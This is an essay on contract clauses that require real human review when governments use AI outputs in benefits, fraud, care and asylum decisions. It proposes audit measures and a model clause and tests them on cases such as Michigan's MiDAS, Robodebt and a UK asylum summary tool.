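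These checks work better for the red lines on surveillance and weapons than for the one on high-stakes decisions. Keeping the model in the cloud makes it harder to build into a drone, but officials can still use a cloud model on an office computer to refuse benefits or withdraw security clearances. A classifier might catch a prompt that asks the model to rank citizens by loyalty, but it could not tell whether an officer read the evidence before approving the withdrawal of a clearance.

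The cleared engineers are the most promising of the three. Someone who helps build the system can see whether it waits for an approval, what the official sees before giving it and how many approvals are due each day. But OpenAI has not published how many such staff it has, which projects they see or whether they may read case records. Secrecy rules may also prevent them from telling colleagues what they find.

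OpenAI's later statements are more modest. In its July principles, OpenAI acknowledged that in highly sensitive environments "our visibility may appropriately be limited". It said it should not deploy powerful systems where "no appropriate actor" can meaningfully oversee their use. It also said that government oversight officials should be able to oversee use in high-risk cases, with help from audit logs or classifiers where the risk justifies them. OpenAI's *Strengthening democratic oversight in national security* (2026), published in August, states that the company does not and should not oversee the government.

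That is more believable than a claim of independent verification, at least for high-stakes decisions. It also means that the red line depends on officials whom OpenAI does not control. A contract could at least name those officials and require the customer to give them the records they need.

### What time, overrides and seeded errors can prove

Someone with access to the customer's records could use three measures. Reviewing time is the easiest to check. Suppose a reviewer signs 40 files a day and her office reports that she spends 15 minutes on each. That would take 10 hours. If she works only seven, either the office's figure is wrong or somebody else did part of the work.

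This calculation can expose hurried review, but a reviewer with only 20 files a day may still not read them. The records are also easy to manipulate. If she opens ten files at once and leaves them open for 15 minutes, each will show 15 minutes of review. Adding up the recorded time would reveal this, since the total would exceed her hours at work. But this check would fail if the office spread her approvals across the logins of five colleagues who never review anything.

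Average review times can hide nominal review even when nobody manipulates the figures. A reviewer who spends an hour on each of six difficult files and 90 seconds on each of the other 34 averages more than ten minutes per file. An auditor should look at the shortest reviews and check whether they were of refusals or of grants that needed little checking.

The number of overrides is an upper limit on the number of errors reviewers caught. Suppose a model recommends 10,000 refusals in a year and 4 per cent of them, or 400, are wrong. If reviewers override 20 recommendations, they catch at most 5 per cent of the errors, and at least 380 people are wrongly refused.

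The 4 per cent error rate is the hard figure to establish. An auditor could draw 300 recommendations at random and have experienced officials decide those claims afresh, without seeing the model's answer. If they found 12 wrong, the best estimate would be 4 per cent, and the true figure would probably lie between 2 and 7 per cent. Even at 2 per cent there would be 200 errors, and 20 overrides could have caught at most a tenth of them. Counting successful appeals instead would miss many errors, because many people never contest a wrong decision.

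An office can raise the ceiling by overriding more recommendations. If staff correct a misspelt street name in 400 recommendations and log each correction as an override, the ceiling rises to 100 per cent although nobody's result has changed. The count should include only overrides that change the outcome, and the auditor should check some of them, since reversing outcomes at random would also raise the ceiling.

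An auditor can test detection directly by placing wrong recommendations, called seeded errors, among real cases. If reviewers catch all 60 seeded errors, the auditor can conclude with 95 per cent confidence that they miss no more than about 5 per cent of errors like these. Reviewers who missed 5 per cent would have about a 4.6 per cent chance of catching all 60 (0.95 to the power of 60). If the auditor seeds only ten errors and reviewers catch them all, the miss rate could still be as high as 26 per cent. To show that it is below 1 per cent, reviewers would have to catch all of about 300 seeded errors.

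Far fewer seeded errors are needed to detect a reviewer who approves almost everything. A reviewer who normally caught half of such errors would miss ten in a row only about once in a thousand tries, so ten straight misses would be strong evidence that her review is nominal. Even 60 seeded errors would take only 15 hours to review at 15 minutes each. That is little time for a whole office, but a lot if the auditor wants the same certainty about every reviewer.

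An office that chooses its own seeded errors can make them obvious. A reviewer might catch every refusal that gives the wrong claimant's name and still miss the cousin's loan repayment. Staff may also warn one another, or recognise the test files because they lack the usual record of phone calls. A reviewer who rejects half of all recommendations at random will catch about half the errors, so the auditor also has to count the correct recommendations the reviewer rejected.

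The most realistic tests would come from real mistakes, such as refusals that earlier appeals overturned. The auditor could copy those files, change the names and make sure the system sends no letters. The supplier should not run the test secretly by making its model give wrong answers. Hidden errors would be much harder to defend than hidden restrictions, and according to Bloomberg Government's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label*, a Justice Department lawyer said in May that the military already feared restrictions in Anthropic's software "that the government isn't aware of".

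### Audit clauses that check the supplier

Public contracts contain few terms that would support any of these checks. The Federation of American Scientists' *How State Should Purchase AI to Ensure Accountable Use* (2026) analysed thousands of state AI contracts in California, Florida and Utah. It classified 77 per cent of the provisions as boilerplate, 5.3 per cent as addressing transparency and 2.4 per cent as addressing fairness and accountability.

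The European Commission's *Model contractual clauses for the public procurement of High-Risk AI* (2025), an optional template for public bodies, goes much further. The supplier must build a system that automatically records events and that people can effectively oversee. Reviewers must be able to understand its limits, stay alert to over-reliance on its output, disregard or reverse a result, and stop the system. The supplier must keep the logs under its control throughout the contract and hand them over at the end.

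The template also gives the public body strong audit rights. The public body can audit once a calendar year and after any substantial modification, and can bring in an independent auditor. The supplier must provide information, let the auditor interview its staff, and give the auditor access to its premises. If an audit reveals defects and the supplier doesn't fix them by a reasonable deadline, the supplier is in default. The public body may publish the audit's conclusions.

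All of these checks apply to the supplier, and no clause obliges the public body to review anything properly. The county could buy a system with an excellent override button, pass every audit under the template and still give its caseworker one minute to review each refusal. Sanchez-Graells argues more broadly, in *No meaningful progress on EU model clauses for AI procurement*, that the clauses by design contain no substantive constraints on how anyone develops or uses AI.

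American drafting also has the buyer check the supplier. GovWin's *GSA Delays Inclusion of AI Clause in Upcoming MAS Refresh* reports that the GSA's March draft would have let the government test a supplier's system at any time with the government's own benchmarks. This makes sense for a buyer that wants to know whether a product works, but a use restriction also needs the supplier to check the customer. The European audit terms would be a good start if the parties' roles were reversed, so that the customer had to make its reviewers available for interviews and correct its defects by a deadline.

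### Privacy, sovereignty and records the customer keeps

Customers have good reasons to refuse to let the supplier do the checking itself. The woman gave the county her bank statements to get help with her rent. She did not expect an AI company's staff to read them, and a monitoring programme meant to protect her would expose her finances to a second organisation.

The GSA's revised draft would also have made such monitoring difficult in federal contracts. According to PolicyRisk's *GSA Seeks Input on AI Data Protection Regulations*, contractors would have to restrict human access to government data, keep the data only when reasonably necessary, and delete it when the contract ended. Crowell & Moring reports that government data generally includes both inputs and outputs, so a supplier could not count on keeping its own copy of the recommendations to check later.

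Besides privacy, a foreign government would worry about US access to its data. Securosis warned European customers in June that sharing prompts with Anthropic could expose them to the CLOUD Act, which lets US authorities demand data that US companies hold abroad. The US government already saw Anthropic's limits as a veto over its operations, and a supplier that read officials' case files would seem even more to be supervising the state.

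The best reply is that the customer can keep the records and an auditor with the right clearance can read them, so the supplier doesn't need to do either. Part of the technology already exists. Bedrock customers can log every request and response, along with the role that made the call, and AWS says that neither it nor the model's developer can see those logs.

But such a log covers only the model's part. The county's own case system would have to record, under the same case number, which documents the caseworker opened, how long she spent on them, what she decided and what happened on appeal. Even a simple record can be useful. In Michigan, a court could later tell from the word "batch" in the files which stages the software had completed. The records also have to outlast the system. The Austrian employment service deleted its data before the court case ended.

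A customer that keeps all the evidence can also change it. One safeguard is for the county to send the supplier a short code each night, calculated from that day's log. The code reveals nothing about the claimants, but recalculating it gives a different result if anyone has edited the log. A matching code would prove that nobody had changed the record since the code was sent, though not that the record was true when the caseworker made it.

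### Who should read them

An independent auditor is probably the best regular check for a county. It can compare thousands of files, draw the random sample and place the seeded errors, and it needs to share only the results with the supplier. Its weakness is that it may want to be hired again. The public body usually pays the auditor under the European template. This works when the audit concerns the supplier, but it would create a conflict of interest if the audit concerned the public body's own staff. The parties could instead choose the auditor together and fix its fee and term in advance.

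An inspector general, a watchdog inside a US government agency, can legally demand records and may already have access to classified ones. For the Pentagon, that makes an inspector general a better choice than an outside firm, which might see very little. But inspectors general examine their agency's conduct rather than enforce a company's contract, and the president can remove those of the main federal departments. A small county may have no equivalent office.

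OpenAI plans to spend $5 million over one year on training, technical support and credits for oversight bodies. It also plans to test tools that help authorised reviewers examine the inputs, outputs and tool use behind government decisions. The oversight bodies, not OpenAI, would keep the evidence and findings. If the tools covered only those three kinds of record, an inspector could reconstruct what the model did but could not tell whether the official had opened the file.

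Courts can order a reluctant agency to produce its records and can question the people who signed its decisions. But they usually act only after someone has sued, and the Dutch childcare cases show how little a judge may learn from one family's paperwork. Courts would be more useful if they had an auditor's figures. If a woman could show that reviewers in her county had missed nine of ten seeded errors in the month her claim was refused, the county would find it hard to argue that the signature on her letter meant somebody had considered the claim.

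## A clause built from the evidence and tested on the cases

Every wording that suppliers now use would have allowed, or arguably allowed, at least one of the failures in Michigan, Australia, the Netherlands or Arkansas. The nine-part model clause below is an original draft meant to close those gaps. No supplier or government has adopted it, and a lawyer would have to adapt it to local law. "System" means the supplier's model and any software that acts on its results. The figures in square brackets are starting points for negotiation.

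The clause contains no outright bans, because a supplier can keep those in its general policy. OpenAI's policy, for example, already forbids customers from predicting whether someone will commit a crime based solely on profiling or personal traits.

### The rule and what it covers

> 1. The Customer must not take an adverse high-stakes decision about an identifiable person if an Output largely settles the result, or if an Output contributes to the result and nobody has first carried out a Real Review. This applies whether or not any law or policy requires a person to approve the decision. An Output largely settles a result if the other evidence a person examined before deciding would not support that result.

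The clause needs both a weight test and a review test, and failing either one is a breach. Michigan shows why the weight test is needed, because examiners could have spent an hour on each unanswered questionnaire and would still have had to find fraud. The county's one-minute refusals show why the review test is needed. A supplier may need hundreds of decisions to measure an output's weight, but a single file can show that nobody opened the bank statements.

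The second sentence removes the main weakness of the Pentagon clause, which might never have applied to Robodebt.

> 2. "Output" means a score, flag, ranking, recommendation or result of a fixed formula, or a summary that leaves out or characterises facts. Outputs from several models count together. A translation or an index is not an Output if the decision-maker also has the original.

The clause covers the summary in the housing claim and Robodebt's averaging formula, both of which fall outside Anthropic's review duties. It counts outputs together so that an agency can't avoid the prohibition by splitting one risk score into four.

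> 3. A decision is high-stakes if it seriously affects a person's rights, liberty, safety, legal status, livelihood or access to essential services. These always count: refusing, reducing, suspending or ending a benefit, care or housing; recovering a benefit debt of any size; finding that someone committed fraud; refusing or withdrawing a permit, immigration status or security clearance; making someone miss a payment that is due; and ranking people for something when there is not enough for all of them. A flag counts if the Customer records it against the person, shares it, or uses it to hold a payment or start a home visit or formal interview.

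The list settles cases that an effects test handles badly, such as small debts and short freezes, and the effects test covers any decisions the parties forgot to list.

### The reviewer

> 4. "Real Review" means that, before the decision takes effect, a named person who is free to reach a different result examines the original evidence on every point the decision depends on, considers the affected person's reply on those points, and records what they examined and the reasons for their decision. The reviewer must understand the subject and the System's known weaknesses, have at least [20] minutes per case, and be able to suspend a result while someone reconsiders a rule. Disagreeing with an Output must require no more paperwork than agreeing. If delay would endanger someone, the review may follow within [two] days. The Customer must tell the affected person that it used an Output, and give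 reasons, whether or not a Real Review took place.

The clause requires a record of each case because Uber's written procedure could not show what its staff had done about three drivers. The right to reply gives the housing claimant a chance to explain her cousin's payment. The power to suspend a result addresses rules like Michigan's wage averaging, which careful reading could not have corrected.

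A fixed minimum time is crude because some refusals are simple. The parties could set the minimum by timing experienced staff on a sample of real files. Without any minimum, the county could return to 420 refusals a day.

The duty to give notice and reasons applies to every adverse decision that used an output, so that nobody else goes without an explanation as the interviewed Uber driver did.

> 5. Where the law allows, the System may grant, renew or increase something without a Real Review if the decision is wholly favourable to the person and does not reduce what is available to other applicants.

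This follows Anthropic's exemption for favourable recommendations, with a last condition for budgets that run out.

### Proof, evasion and repair

> 6. If an Output contributed to an adverse high-stakes decision, the parties will presume a breach of part 1 unless the Customer produces records, made at the time, that show otherwise. The Customer must also have reviewers decide a random sample of cases without seeing the Output, and compare the results.

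The customer holds the evidence, so it carries the burden of proof, as Uber did in Amsterdam. European agencies already have a related duty under the GDPR, which requires organisations to be able to demonstrate that they comply with data protection principles, as the CJEU repeated in the SCHUFA judgment. The random sample tests whether officials follow the model or merely agree with it.

> 7. Each approval covers only one person. A check by a second model is not a Real Review. The Customer must bind its contractors to this clause and is responsible for their breaches.

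The first two sentences rule out batch approvals and automated checking. The rule on contractors fills a gap in current policy. Since November, OpenAI has required its approval for services that give other people direct access to its models, but not for an application merely because it has a model built in. A firm that sells the county a finished claims system might not need that approval.

> 8. Each year an independent auditor chosen by both parties checks a random sample of decisions, including some about people the System did not select, and tests whether reviewers catch deliberately planted errors. If more than [5] per cent of the sampled adverse decisions breach this clause, the Customer must stop using Outputs for that kind of adverse decision, continue existing payments, and reopen every affected case since the last satisfactory audit. It must tell the people concerned, repay what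 it wrongly took, and keep its records for [six] years even if it stops using the System. The Supplier receives the findings but no case files.

The only remedy OpenAI mentioned for a breach by the Pentagon was termination. Terminating a benefits office's contract could hurt claimants, so Part 8 stops only the adverse uses.

Michigan's experience supports the duty to reopen cases. In its interim review of cases with staff involvement, the Michigan Unemployment Insurance Agency found that 5 per cent of the fraud findings it reversed involved no overpayment, so they could never have been justified. In another 7.5 per cent, the information that decided the reversal had reached the agency after its original decision and remained on file. The two reviews led to refunds of more than $20.8 million, according to the Michigan Talent Investment Agency.

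> 9. Part 1 does not apply where a statute names the kind of decision, authorises the Customer to automate it, and guarantees notice, reasons, reconsideration by a person and an appeal.

This lets a legislature overrule the supplier openly. The statute has to name the kind of decision. Otherwise, a general permission to use computers, like Australia's, could have exempted Robodebt. A supplier that wants a stricter exception could add the CJEU's requirement that a national law authorising automated decisions also mandate appropriate statistical methods and steps to minimise and correct errors.

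### Five wordings on the same cases

The table assumes that each office had bought its software under each wording in turn. "Solely automated" and "without human review" appear only as contract phrases, without court rulings or exceptions. The Pentagon column applies only the sentence on high-stakes decisions. The permit is for residence, and the software renews it by itself because nobody disputes the renewal.

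| Case | "Solely automated" | "Without human review" | Pentagon clause | OpenAI's July principles | Model clause |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MiDAS, computer alone | Prohibited | Prohibited | Disputed | Prohibited | Prohibited |
| MiDAS, staff involved | Disputed | Probably permitted | Permitted | Disputed | Prohibited |
| Robodebt | Prohibited | Prohibited | Probably permitted | Prohibited | Prohibited |
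| Dutch flags | Disputed | Disputed | Permitted | Disputed | Disputed in part |
| Arkansas | Disputed | Disputed | Permitted | Disputed | Prohibited |
| SCHUFA score | Disputed | Disputed | Permitted | Disputed | Prohibited unless lenders' records rebut it |
| Translating a file | Permitted | Permitted | Permitted | Permitted | Permitted |
| Renewing an undisputed permit | Prohibited | Prohibited | Permitted unless a rule requires approval | Disputed | Permitted |
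| Drafting a letter after an official has decided | Permitted | Permitted | Permitted | Permitted | Permitted |

**MiDAS.** How the Pentagon clause applies depends on whether the law required a person to make fraud findings, and the agency and the Labor Department disagreed about that. Where staff took part, a literal reader would say the decision was not solely automated, but European regulators would disregard an employee who had no influence on the result. The July principles require human judgment to be "meaningful in practice, not merely formal", which suggests they would prohibit MiDAS. But OpenAI would still have had to decide whether following a fixed set of rules counted as "appropriate" judgment.

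The disputes over the Dutch flags all concern whether choosing a family for a check affects it enough to count. The Hague court and the German commentary on Article 22 disagree on this. The word "trigger" in the July principles fits a flag that opens an investigation, but an official carried out a check between the flag and any demand for money. The model clause prohibits using a flag to suspend a payment or start a formal inquiry when the official doesn't know the reason for the flag. It is unclear whether the clause covers families whose files an official merely opened and closed. The clause also doesn't immediately stop a skewed selection that produces correct findings. The auditor's sample of people the system did not select could expose that pattern, but perhaps a year late.

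In Arkansas, a nurse took part, so the state could argue that the allocation of care was neither solely automated nor free of human review. The better reading is that she assessed the patient and nobody reviewed the number of hours. The July principles cover the "denial" of essential services, which may not include this case because most patients kept some care, although losing hours could directly affect their safety. The model clause prohibits the arrangement because the nurse could not change the result. The federal funder had ruled out restoring her discretion, so the state would have had to stop using the formula to cut care or buy from another supplier, unless a statute met the conditions in part 9.

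**SCHUFA.** Outside the EU, a contract that bans "solely automated" decisions does not automatically adopt the CJEU's reading. Verfassungsblog (2023) explains that the score was clearly produced automatically, but that it was less clear whether a score is a decision. If the contract instead bans decisions made "without human review", the result depends on what the lender's staff did with the application. The July principles may not cover a private loan, because it may be neither a right nor an essential service. Under the model clause, SCHUFA would have had to bind its lenders to keep records of review, and the presumption of breach would stand if they kept none.

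The first two wordings prohibit renewing the permit automatically, even though the renewal harms nobody, because it decides someone's legal status with no person involved. The July principles also cover legal status, whichever way the decision goes. But OpenAI says in the principles' passage on the use of force that appropriate judgment "does not require a human decision on every discrete system action". An agency could apply that reasoning to renewals, and a less careful agency could apply it to refusals.

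Translation can do more harm than the table suggests. An official who cannot read the original has no way to spot a mistranslated sentence, and the model clause relies on the claimant to correct it when she replies.

The model clause does well in this test partly because it was first drafted from these cases. A case outside the set is a fairer test.

### An asylum refusal based on a summary

An official deciding whether someone is a refugee may have to read an interview transcript of 50 pages or more. Since April 2026, asylum caseworkers at the UK Home Office, the interior ministry, have had a tool that summarizes these transcripts. *The Use of ChatGPT in Asylum Decisions*, by the British digital rights organization Open Rights Group, identifies the underlying model as OpenAI's GPT-4o, which the ministry accesses through Microsoft. The ministry does not tell claimants that it uses the tool.

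Norris (2026), the minister then responsible, told Parliament in *Asylum* that officials must read all the evidence before deciding a claim and cannot use the tool to decide it. *The Home Office Is Using AI to Summarise Asylum Interviews* (Illingworth, 2026) describes the summary as what the official actually reads. Neither source gives figures on how often officials open the transcript.

The best available evidence is ambiguous about whether officials who use the tool still read the whole transcript. The Home Office's *Evaluation of AI trials in the asylum decision making process* (2025) found that officials with the tool reviewed transcripts 23 minutes faster on average, a saving of 32 per cent, which implies about 49 minutes instead of 72. A summary can legitimately save time by reminding an official of a case she already knows, but skipping pages would produce the same saving. In Open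 Rights Group's legal opinion, *The Use of Artificial Intelligence Tools by Government* (2026), three barristers treat the tool, based on what they know of it, as helping officials decide rather than deciding for them. They also doubt that it could save time if officials had to check every summary against the whole transcript.

The Home Office found decisions of similar quality with and without the tool, and the officials it interviewed said the summaries had not influenced them. But specialists had first read every summary and removed the 9 per cent that were inaccurate or incomplete, so the pilot could not show what officials do with a bad one.

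After the rollout, specialists checked 203 summaries and failed 45. The 203 summaries were roughly 0.3 per cent of the estimated caseload, according to the Electronic Immigration Network's *Open Rights Group raises concerns over Home Office AI asylum tools*. The 22 per cent failure rate may not be comparable with the pilot's 9 per cent, because the specialists may have used different criteria. Illingworth reports that specialists using the newer marking form score whether a summary left out the most important facts, but a low score on this cannot make the summary fail.

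Suppose an official breaks the ministry's rule and decides from the summary alone. On page 31 of a 54-page transcript, a man says police came to his brother's house looking for him a month after he fled. The summary records that nobody arrested him and that he left on his own passport. Both statements are true, but the summary omits the police visit. The official concludes that the authorities have no interest in him and refuses his claim.

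Most of the wordings would probably allow this. The official weighed the facts she had and wrote the decision herself, so the decision was not solely automated. She reviewed something, and she gave any approval that the Pentagon clause might require. The July principles come closer to prohibiting it because they require meaningful judgment, but the model neither made the refusal nor automatically triggered it.

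Under the model clause, the summary is an output because it left out a fact, and refusing immigration status is on the list. The official examined no other evidence, so nothing would support the refusal if the summary were removed from the file. A supplier would not need to calculate how often officials follow the tool, which helps here because a summary makes no recommendation to follow or override. The official also did no real review, since she never opened the transcript. A log of the documents she opened would prove the breach, and without a log the presumption would apply.

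To comply, the official would have to read the transcript and put the decisive points to the man before refusing him. The ministry could also show him the summary, which the barristers think fairness requires. He knows about the police visit and would probably notice it was missing. The barristers suggest that a tool might instead index the transcript, for instance by listing the paragraphs that mention torture. An index would make page 31 easier to find if the model identified the visit as important.

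The clause could still fail here. An official could leave the transcript open for 50 minutes and write the refusal from the summary, and the log would show no problem. Another might read every page but give the police visit too little weight because the summary had already persuaded her. An auditor could look for both problems by giving officials test files whose summaries omit one decisive fact and counting how many notice.

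### Too broad, too expensive, too much to ask

The clause is broad. Nearly every summary leaves something out, so nearly every refusal in an office that uses summaries would need a real review. But an official who decides a refusal properly already reads the evidence, hears the person and gives reasons, which is most of what part 4 requires. The clause adds a burden mainly where an office has stopped doing these things.

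This objection is stronger when the model is very accurate, because most of a reviewer's reversals may then be mistakes. The clause allows for these mistakes because a wrong refusal usually does more harm than a wrong grant. If the random sample shows that, for a particular kind of decision, mistaken reversals do more harm than correct ones prevent, the parties should renegotiate the review for that kind.

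The staff time needed for review depends on how many decisions are adverse. Suppose a county handles 30,000 claims a year and the model properly approves 24,000 of them. Reviewing the other 6,000 for 20 minutes each would take 2,000 hours, which is the work of between one and two full-time staff. Deciding all 30,000 by hand at the same pace would take 10,000 hours, so the county keeps four-fifths of the time that full automation would save. A yearly audit of 300 random files and 60 seeded errors would add about 120 hours. The saving would be much smaller in an office that refuses most applications.

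OpenAI itself has warned that oversight becomes nearly impossible when small teams use paper-era methods to review systems that work at machine speed. That is a good reason to audit samples and build better tools, but an agency can also choose how fast it refuses people.

Skipping review has costs too. The barristers cite a newspaper report that each asylum appeal costs around £4,000. If an official's time costs £40 an hour, the 23 minutes that the summary saves are worth about £15. One extra appeal in every 260 cases would cancel the saving.

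The objection that no government would sign this clause is strongest for the Pentagon. It fought Anthropic over narrower limits, and it would probably reject both the presumption of breach and an auditor chosen jointly with a company. A county or a European ministry is more likely to sign. The clause addresses two of the more serious complaints about supplier limits by leaving case files with the agency and allowing a legislature to override the clause.

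Suppliers also have an opportunity to ask for a stricter clause. OpenAI now bars national security and law enforcement uses that it has not reviewed and approved, and it may require written terms for them. A supplier that asks alone may lose the sale to one that does not. OpenAI asked the Pentagon to offer its February terms to every AI company, and suppliers could ask an agency to do the same with a stricter clause. Even so, a large agency with several willing suppliers could refuse these requests.

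### A shorter fallback

A supplier that cannot get the full clause could propose this one:

> The Customer must not use the System to refuse, reduce, suspend or withdraw anything listed in the Schedule unless a named person, free to decide otherwise, has first examined the original evidence in the case and recorded the reasons. This applies whether or not the law requires human approval. The Customer must keep the records for [six] years, show them to [a named inspector] on request, and reopen any case decided in breach of this clause.

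The fallback would still prohibit the automatic findings in Michigan. If its schedule listed debt recovery and care hours, it would also cover Robodebt and the Arkansas case. The asylum refusal would breach it too, because the official never opened the transcript.

This version of the clause omits the weight test, so an official who opens the evidence and then adopts the model's answer would comply. It also omits the minimum time, so the county's one-minute approvals would be allowed again if the caseworker glanced at each bank statement. It does not cover the Dutch method of selecting families, or harmful decisions that nobody thought to list. The supplier would have to prove a breach without a random sample or seeded errors.

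If an agency rejects even that, the supplier could ask to delete one condition from the Pentagon clause, which restricts only those high-stakes decisions that another rule already reserves for a human approver. Deleting that eleven-word condition would bring the contract much closer to the red line that OpenAI published. The clause would still leave "assume" and "high-stakes" undefined, and an official could still approve a decision without reading the file.
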